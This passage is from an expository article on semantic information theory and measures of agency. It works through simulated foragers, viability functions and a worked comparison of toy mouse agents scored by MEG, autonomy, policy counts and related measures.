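A variant of the agent moves away from its target. It resembles a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims the other way.

| | Agent that seeks food | Agent that avoids food |
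|---|---|---|
| Information held (bits) | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Semantic information (bits) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Value of information (bits) | 22.1 | −13.7 |
| Value per bit held | 9.5 | −5.9 |

Both agents have the same amount of semantic information, because the measure counts all the bits that affect survival, whether they help or harm it. MEG similarly gives equal scores for pursuing a goal and avoiding it. Only the value of the information, which can be positive or negative, distinguishes help from harm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert see negative value as an advantage of the theory, because philosophers have long wanted an account of meaning in which a system can be mistaken.

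The last row divides the benefit of the information by the minimum work physically needed to acquire it. That work could instead have lowered the system's entropy by one bit for each bit acquired, so a ratio of 9.5 means that the information lowers entropy 9.5 times as much as the work would have. For large animals the ratio would be enormous. For example, acquiring one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while knowing which of two places has a hamburger with a million joules of energy gains an animal half a million joules on average.

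A rough count of deaths explains the value of 22.1 bits. After scrambling, the agent starves if the food is at one end and its target isn't on that side, which happens in 6 of 25 cases. The model assigns an entropy of 100 bits to being dead, because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. Those deaths account for a loss of about 24 bits, close to the full model's result. With 1,000 bits assigned to death, the value would have been roughly ten times as high, but the semantic information would still have been 1.37 bits. The value and the ratio are therefore hard to interpret without a realistic estimate of the entropy of a dead system.

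This particular agent needs 1.37 bits, but another agent could survive on less. An agent that heads for the food when the food is at either end, and otherwise picks a direction at random, also always eats. Its direction contains only 0.4 bits about the food's location. The optimal intervention can't reveal that less information would be enough, because it only redistributes the targets that the original agent already had.

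### Information gathered along the way

The birds and the five-location agent start with what they need to know, so theirs is *stored* semantic information. A bacterium that swims towards food keeps measuring the concentration of nutrients as it goes. For such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert define *observed* semantic information, which replaces the initial mutual information with *transfer entropy*:

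I(X_{t+1}; Y_t | X_t)

Here X is the system's state and Y is the environment's state, so this is the information flowing from the environment into the system, as in the autonomy measures. The total for a period is the sum over all the steps in that period.

The intervention now changes the dynamics instead of the starting distribution, but the rest of the procedure is the same. At every step, the system responds only to the group that the environment's state belongs to, not to the exact state, while the environment responds to the system as before. If the bacterium's viability falls when its responses no longer depend on the true direction of the food, it was observing something it needed. This test distinguishes observation from the information that two physical systems in contact nearly always pick up about each other.

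### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager. It moves in a straight line at constant speed, burning fuel. When it detects food, it turns towards it and keeps going until it collects something. It dies when its fuel runs out, and its viability is its expected lifetime. The main simulations used these parameters, with distances in units of the collection radius:

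| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance at which the forager collects food | 1 |
| Distance at which it detects food | 4 |
| Side of the square world | 100 |
| Average number of pieces of food | 1,000 |
| Energy in one piece of food | 10% of a full tank |
| Distance travelled on a full tank | 20 |
| Fuel at the start | Half a tank |

Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor. The forager turns in a direction that is off by a random angle of up to 180η degrees either way, where η runs from 0 for a perfect sensor to 1 for a useless one. Each detection transfers log₂(1/η) bits. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

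Starting from a perfect sensor, more noise at first makes almost no difference to how long the forager lives. Past a certain point its lifetime drops quickly. They call this point the *semantic threshold* and derive it from geometry. A forager that aims slightly wrong still collects the food if its path passes within the collection radius, so it begins to miss when

sin(πη) = collection radius / detection radius

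With radii of 1 and 4, this happens at an error of 14.5 degrees, or 3.6 bits per detection. The researchers define *viability per bit* as the slope of expected lifetime against information. It is low for a very bad sensor, because an extra bit barely improves the sensor. It peaks near the threshold and is low again above it, because extra accuracy there barely extends the forager's lifetime. The threshold did not move when they changed the forager's speed or let it search by random walks and other patterns.

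However, the threshold isn't the minimum information that the forager needs to stay alive. With a detection radius of 8, the threshold would be 4.6 bits, simply because reaching food further away takes a more accurate aim. How much the forager needs its sensor depends on how much food there is and how fast the forager moves. A forager with a useless sensor still bumps into food, and at the speed in the table it lives 1.7 times as long as its starting fuel would last. At two and a half times that speed, it would collect energy as fast as it burned it and hardly ever starve.

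The model also shows a problem with the original definition, in which the threshold is the least information that leaves viability exactly the same. With any sensor noise, the forager takes longer routes to its food, and its lifetime falls very slightly. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that the forager needs a perfect sensor, which transfers infinitely many bits. The threshold makes sense only if "the same viability" means "nearly the same".

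### Later models and planned experiments

*Semantic Information in MC* (2024) builds this tolerance into the definition. In its model of a bacterium that follows nutrients, observed semantic information is the least transfer entropy with which the bacterium can reach a fixed percentage of its highest attainable viability. Viability levelled off once the bacterium had enough information when nutrients were plentiful, but kept rising with more information when they were scarce. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), a workshop report, summarises this line of work as showing that a bacterium can survive as well as possible without maximising its mutual information with the environment.

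Other models also have thresholds. *Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Daisy World, a simulated planet whose flowers help regulate its temperature, and others in networks of coupled oscillators, where the threshold depends on how the oscillators are connected.

All of these results come from simulations. Magarini and Stano (2021), in *Synthetic Cells Engaged in Molecular Communication*, suggested using artificial cells to study semantic information, and Bartlett and colleagues still list this as a proposal. A researcher would send chemical signals to the cells and see whether their responses help them. Artificial cells have improved since 2021, and in July 2026 Quanta Magazine reported that Katarzyna Adamala's team had used non-living parts to build a cell that grows and divides.

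The other detailed proposal uses a flow reactor, a vessel with a steady supply of fresh chemicals. Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025) worked out the theory in *Information bounds production in replicator systems*. The reactor would contain molecules that copy themselves, some better in weak light and others in strong light. The experimenter would vary the light. After a period of strong light, the molecules that copy themselves better in strong light are more common, so the mixture acts as a simple memory of the recent light. If successive periods tend to be alike, this memory should increase production in proportion to the mutual information between them. Chemists have already made suitable molecules.

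As of December 2026, nobody appears to have carried out either experiment. The closest work is in genetics, where researchers disable a gene and measure how growth or survival changes. Bartlett and colleagues describe semantic information as an "information knockout" by analogy with these gene knockouts. But a gene knockout damages the mechanism as well as the information in it, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling only makes the information wrong.

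### Semantic information as a measure of agency

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the higher a system scores for semantic information, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. They leave open whether to use the amount of semantic information or its value. The amount would give the same score to the agent that avoids food and the one that seeks it, so the value seems the better choice if agency means acting in one's own interest.

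They also hope to find agents automatically by searching for the boundaries, timescales and starting distributions that maximize the score. The timescale matters a great deal. Over an hour, a bird's memory of where it hid food has almost no value, because few birds would starve in an hour without it.

A bigger problem is that the score depends on the starting distribution. The hurricanes scored low because they all traded places within the summertime Caribbean. Over the whole planet, hurricanes occur almost only above warm water, so their locations correlate strongly with sea temperature. Scrambling that correlation would put many hurricanes over land or cold seas, where they would die out within days. The same hurricanes therefore have valuable stored information when the starting distribution covers the whole planet.

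Stored semantic information counts any correlation that helps a system last, even if the system does nothing with it. Even rocks would score above zero under a distribution chosen to maximize their score. Suppose half the fields have acidic soil, with granite in those fields and limestone in the rest. Swapping the rocks at random would put half of the limestone in acidic soil, where it would slowly dissolve, so the rocks' information has value over a long enough period. Observed semantic information is a more promising test of agency because it requires the system to respond to its surroundings.

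A low score can also be misleading. A bird at an always-full feeder would survive even with its memory scrambled, and a forager surrounded by food would survive even with a broken sensor. They have the same abilities as birds and foragers that score high, but they don't need those abilities to survive. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) score agency by how much a system's expected future viability depends on taking the appropriate action, and the bird would presumably score low on that too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert claim only that a high level of semantic information is necessary, and perhaps not sufficient, for being alive.

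### The observer's choice of viability function

Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise theories that define meaningful information by its usefulness for a goal, because the goal comes from the scientist and not from the system. Their own viability function also comes from the scientist, as they say themselves. They give three reasons why this is less of a problem:

- A viability function applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, while a utility function usually fits only one kind of situation.
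- A system nearly always has to survive to achieve anything else, so viability is a minimal part of almost every goal.
- It may be possible to derive viability from the system's own dynamics, for example from the states that it tends to settle into.

The first reason applies to negative entropy, which researchers have mostly replaced with more specific measures. Sowinski and colleagues use expected lifetime, which requires a definition of death. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) goes further by counting information that a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". Its viability function is the probability of being in a chosen set of states. This probability equals the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to those states and 0 to all others, so viability is no longer distinct from utility.

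The third reason is still a hope. The January 2025 preprint of *The Physics of Life*, by Bartlett and colleagues, said that the viability function "is not" an externally imposed utility function. The version published in September says, more accurately, that it "usually" isn't. Still, an observer who has to define what being alive means for a mouse has much less freedom than one who can attribute any goal to it. The always-left mouse can't get a high score here just because someone supposes that it wants to go left.

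*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) drops viability, which removes both the observer's choice and the presumed goal. The method scrambles information as before, but records any change in the system's later path. A weather vane would score well, because its later positions depend on information about the wind.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also link goal-directedness to survival, defining it as "viability-biased maintenance". They object to calling something an agent whenever an observer can identify a state that it tends to return to. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all behave stably, but a thermostat's user sets its standard, while a cell produces and repairs the parts that keep it going. They also distinguish goal-directedness from agency, which in their theory requires a system to adjust how it interacts with its environment in anticipation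 of possible futures. A large amount of semantic information wouldn't establish that a system does this. Their theory describes kinds of organisation and signs to look for, but doesn't yet provide a number to replace Kolchinsky and Wolpert's.

### Goals that do not serve survival

Even an objective viability function would measure only how well information serves survival. A chess program uses information about the board to win, but it continues to exist whether it wins or loses. Scrambling that information would ruin its play without affecting its viability, so the program has no semantic information about the game. If its owner deleted programs that lost, the program would have semantic information about the game, even if it played the same moves.

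Pursuing some goals makes a system less likely to survive. A honeybee that stings a mammal near its hive usually dies, so the information that a bear is coming has negative value for the bee. On this measure, the bee is misusing its information, like the bacterium that swims away from food. If the system is the colony instead of the bee, the same information has positive value, because the sting helps protect the hive.

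For cases like this, biologists often measure growth instead of survival. Bartlett and colleagues treat the *fitness value of information*, the extra growth that information makes possible, as a special kind of semantic information. In the simplest models, where only organisms suited to the next season reproduce, each bit of information about that season can increase growth by at most one doubling of the population per season. This measure accounts for the bee but not the chess program.

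Any utility function could replace viability in this method, which would then measure how much of a system's information matters for that goal. But the modeller would again have to specify the goal, and would need to restrict the possible goals, as MEG does with its target variables. Assuming that the goal is survival avoids the search for a goal, but misses every goal that doesn't affect whether the system survives.

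## The same simple agents scored by each measure

Five mice are enough to show where the measures disagree. They all play the same game. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is and moves to one side. The seeker always goes to the cheese, and the avoider always goes to the other side. The third mouse always goes left, the alternator switches sides every round, and the fifth mouse moves at random.

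Albantakis also scored one set of simple agents by many measures, none of which used a utility function. The scores below are new, unpublished calculations from the measures' definitions. In these calculations, the mouse's state is its last move, its environment is the side where it sees the cheese, and its viability is its chance of getting the cheese. The count compares each mouse with the four deterministic rules for a single round.

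| Mouse | MEG toward the cheese (nats per move) | Count of policies (bits) | Autonomy given the environment, A_0 (bits) | Semantic information (bits per move) | Value of that information (change in the chance of cheese) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0.69 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | near 0 |
| Avoider | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | near 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | near 0 |
| Alternator | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | near 0 |
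| Random | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | near 0 |

The semantic information here is observed, meaning that the mouse gets it by looking. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe nearly the same case, in which a system learns which of two places has food and would find it only half the time if its measurements were scrambled. The stored semantic information is zero for all five mice, because each new coin toss is independent of where a mouse went last.

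The mouse that always goes left and the mouse that moves at random get the same score in every column, although only the first is predictable. Neither mouse responds to the cheese, and neither mouse's last move reduces an observer's uncertainty about its next one.

### Why the columns disagree

The seeker and the avoider tie on MEG and on the amount of semantic information, but the seeker scores highest on the count and the avoider lowest. The count gives credit only for being right, so the avoider gets none for being consistently wrong. MEG and the amount of semantic information reflect only that the mouse's moves depend on the cheese.

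Changing either measure can remove this disagreement. The signed variant of MEG gives the avoider −0.69. Alternatively, one could use a two-sided count, which includes every rule whose success rate is at least as far from one half as the mouse's. Two of the four rules meet this criterion for the seeker, and two do for the avoider, so both mice get 1 bit and the other three get 0, the same ranking as MEG's.

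The seeker's MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, but its count is 2 bits. MEG averages over the situations the mouse meets. Each round has one cheese and two possible moves, so a correct prediction is worth 1 bit. The count scores the whole rule, which has to be right both when the cheese is on the left and when it is on the right. With four doors instead of two sides, MEG would be 2 bits, while the count would be 8 bits, because only one of the 4⁴ = 256 possible rules always finds the cheese.

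The two measures also use different baselines. MEG compares a mouse with random behaviour, so a mouse that gets the cheese half the time scores zero. The count gives it 0.42 bits because one rule in four does worse. That score is not evidence that the mouse seeks cheese, since a rule picked at random from the four scores 0.71 bits on average. If a rule may differ from round to round, the count's score for being right half the time rises with the number of rounds. Ten rounds have 20 situations, and the always-left mouse scores 0.77 bits for being right in half of them. Over the same ten rounds, the seeker scores 20 bits on the count and 10 bits on MEG.

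The largest disagreement is between MEG and autonomy, which rank the seeker and the alternator in opposite orders. The seeker behaves like the copier in the earlier example, and the alternator like the clock.

In this game, no mouse can have the top score on both. A choice between two sides has at most 1 bit of entropy. Whatever part of that bit the cheese's side accounts for is no longer available for the last move to explain. MEG toward the cheese can't exceed the information that the cheese's side gives about the move, so

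MEG (in bits) + A_0 ≤ 1

A mouse that flips a coin each round to decide whether to seek or alternate gets the cheese 75% of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 bits and its autonomy is 0.31 bits.

Albantakis describes a similar tension for the mutual information between an agent's sensors and motors. The mutual information is 1 bit for the seeker and the avoider and 0 for the other three mice. It may fall as an agent becomes more autonomous, because its actions then depend more on its internal state.

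The tension arises here because the mouse's whole state is one move. It isn't a general law, since it wouldn't arise for a seeker that also had an internal clock it didn't use.

The last column shows no differences because a line of code can match any of these mice at finding cheese. Giving the random mouse a fixed list of a thousand coin flips would make its policy much longer to describe but wouldn't help it find cheese. Always going left works just as well and takes only a few bits to describe.

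### Changing one choice at a time

Each row of the next table changes one choice and keeps everything else the same.

| Changed choice | Seeker | Avoider | Always left | Alternator | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG: the target is whether the mouse repeats its last move (nats per move) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Count: rules may also depend on the last move (bits) | 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
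| Autonomy: the cheese's side belongs to the system (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g: a contrived reference computer (bits) | about 1,000 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Semantic information: viability is the negative entropy of the last move (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

#### Target variables

If MEG's target is whether a mouse repeats its last move, the ranking of the four deterministic mice reverses. The alternator never repeats a move and the always-left mouse always does, so each perfectly follows a simple preference about repetition. The seeker repeats its last move half the time, as a random mouse would.

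This target is a fact about the mouse's own actions, which is the kind of target MacDermott and colleagues warn about. But repetition could still be a goal, since an animal that patrols two burrows has a good reason to alternate between them.

#### The measure over policies

The count is much more stable. If a rule may depend on the last move as well as the cheese's side, there are 16 rules instead of four. Only one always gets the cheese, so the seeker's score doubles to 4 bits. Thirteen get it at least half the time in the long run, so the three middle mice score 0.30 bits each. The order of the mice stays the same.

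No probability distribution over policies can reverse that order. For a fixed goal, any policy that does at least as well as the seeker also does at least as well as the alternator, so the seeker's share of policies can't be larger. Changing the distribution can only create or break ties. For example, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* draws policies by picking a random reward and then an optimal policy for it. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, half of the policies drawn are seekers and half are avoiders. The seeker, the always-left mouse, the alternator and the random mouse then all score 1 bit, because in each case only the seekers do at least as well.

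A similar tie can occur when one counts outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* lets the modeller set the baseline to what would happen under some default action. If the default is what an ordinary hungry mouse does, the mouse is already certain to get the cheese, so getting it scores zero bits. To rank the avoider above the seeker, the modeller has to change the preference order, which is the other input that *Measuring Optimization Power* requires.

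#### The system's boundary

In the third row, the cheese's side is part of the system. The seeker is about to respond to that side, so the system's present state now determines the seeker's next move. The seeker's and avoider's scores rise from 0 to 1 bit, the same as the alternator's, although none of the mice has changed its behaviour.

We can also move the boundary inwards and count the mouse's position as part of the environment. Suppose the alternator has no memory and always crosses to the other side. An observer who knows the environment can then predict its next move without knowing anything else about the mouse, so its autonomy drops to 0 and all five mice tie.

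In a working paper that preceded *Autonomy*, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues connect the choice of boundary with the question of which part of the world is credited with controlling an observed effect. For the alternator, control could be credited to the mouse or to the place where it is standing, and the mouse's record of moves is the same in both cases.

#### The reference computer

The choice of reference computer hardly matters for g when the differences between agents are large, but these mice have such simple policies that it can decide the whole ranking. A universal computer could have short built-in codes for the goal of getting the cheese (and the beliefs that go with it) and for the policies of every mouse except the seeker, and need an extra 1,000 bits for every other program. The seeker's policy would then take about 1,000 bits more than its goal, so its g would be about 1,000.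 The other mice would score near zero because their policies have short codes.

With different built-in codes, the avoider, the always-left mouse or the alternator could rank first. Kosoy's constant is larger here than anything the measure could detect in the mice. An ordinary programming language has no such codes, and all five scores stay small when the computer uses one.

#### The viability function

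The last row measures viability by negative entropy, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert did. The seeker goes left half the time and right half the time, so its last move has an entropy of 1 bit. If someone scrambles what it sees, it still goes each way half the time, so its viability doesn't change and its information about the cheese no longer counts as semantic. The mouse that always goes left now has the highest viability of the five, and it needs no information to do so.

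This happens because the last move doesn't record whether the mouse has eaten. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model, the agent's state does record this. If we add a stomach to the mouse, the result depends on timing. If seeing the cheese, moving and eating all happen in one step, their procedure scrambles the mouse's whole response, including its stomach. The scrambled seeker goes to a random side but still ends up full, so it appears not to need its eyes. If moving and eating are separate steps, the scrambled seeker gets the cheese half the time, and the result is again the original 1 bit.

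Other viability functions change the value of semantic information but not its amount. Suppose a mouse dies only if it misses the cheese five times in a row, and viability is its chance of surviving the first five rounds. A mouse with scrambled sight survives with probability 31/32. The seeker's information raises its chance of survival by 1/32, while the avoider's lowers it by 31/32. Both still have 1 bit of semantic information per move.

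#### The coin

Several columns depend on the choice to place the cheese by a fair coin flip. Suppose the cheese instead switches sides every round, in step with the alternator. The alternator and the seeker then make identical moves and get every piece of cheese. Both score 0.69 on MEG toward the cheese. Both also have zero autonomy given the environment, because the cheese's side predicts every move.

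Neither mouse has any observed semantic information, since its last move already reveals where the cheese will be. If someone scrambles the starting positions, the seeker still finds the cheese by looking for it, so it has no stored semantic information. But half of the alternators end up out of step with the cheese and never eat again, so the alternator has 1 bit of stored semantic information, although it never looks at the cheese.
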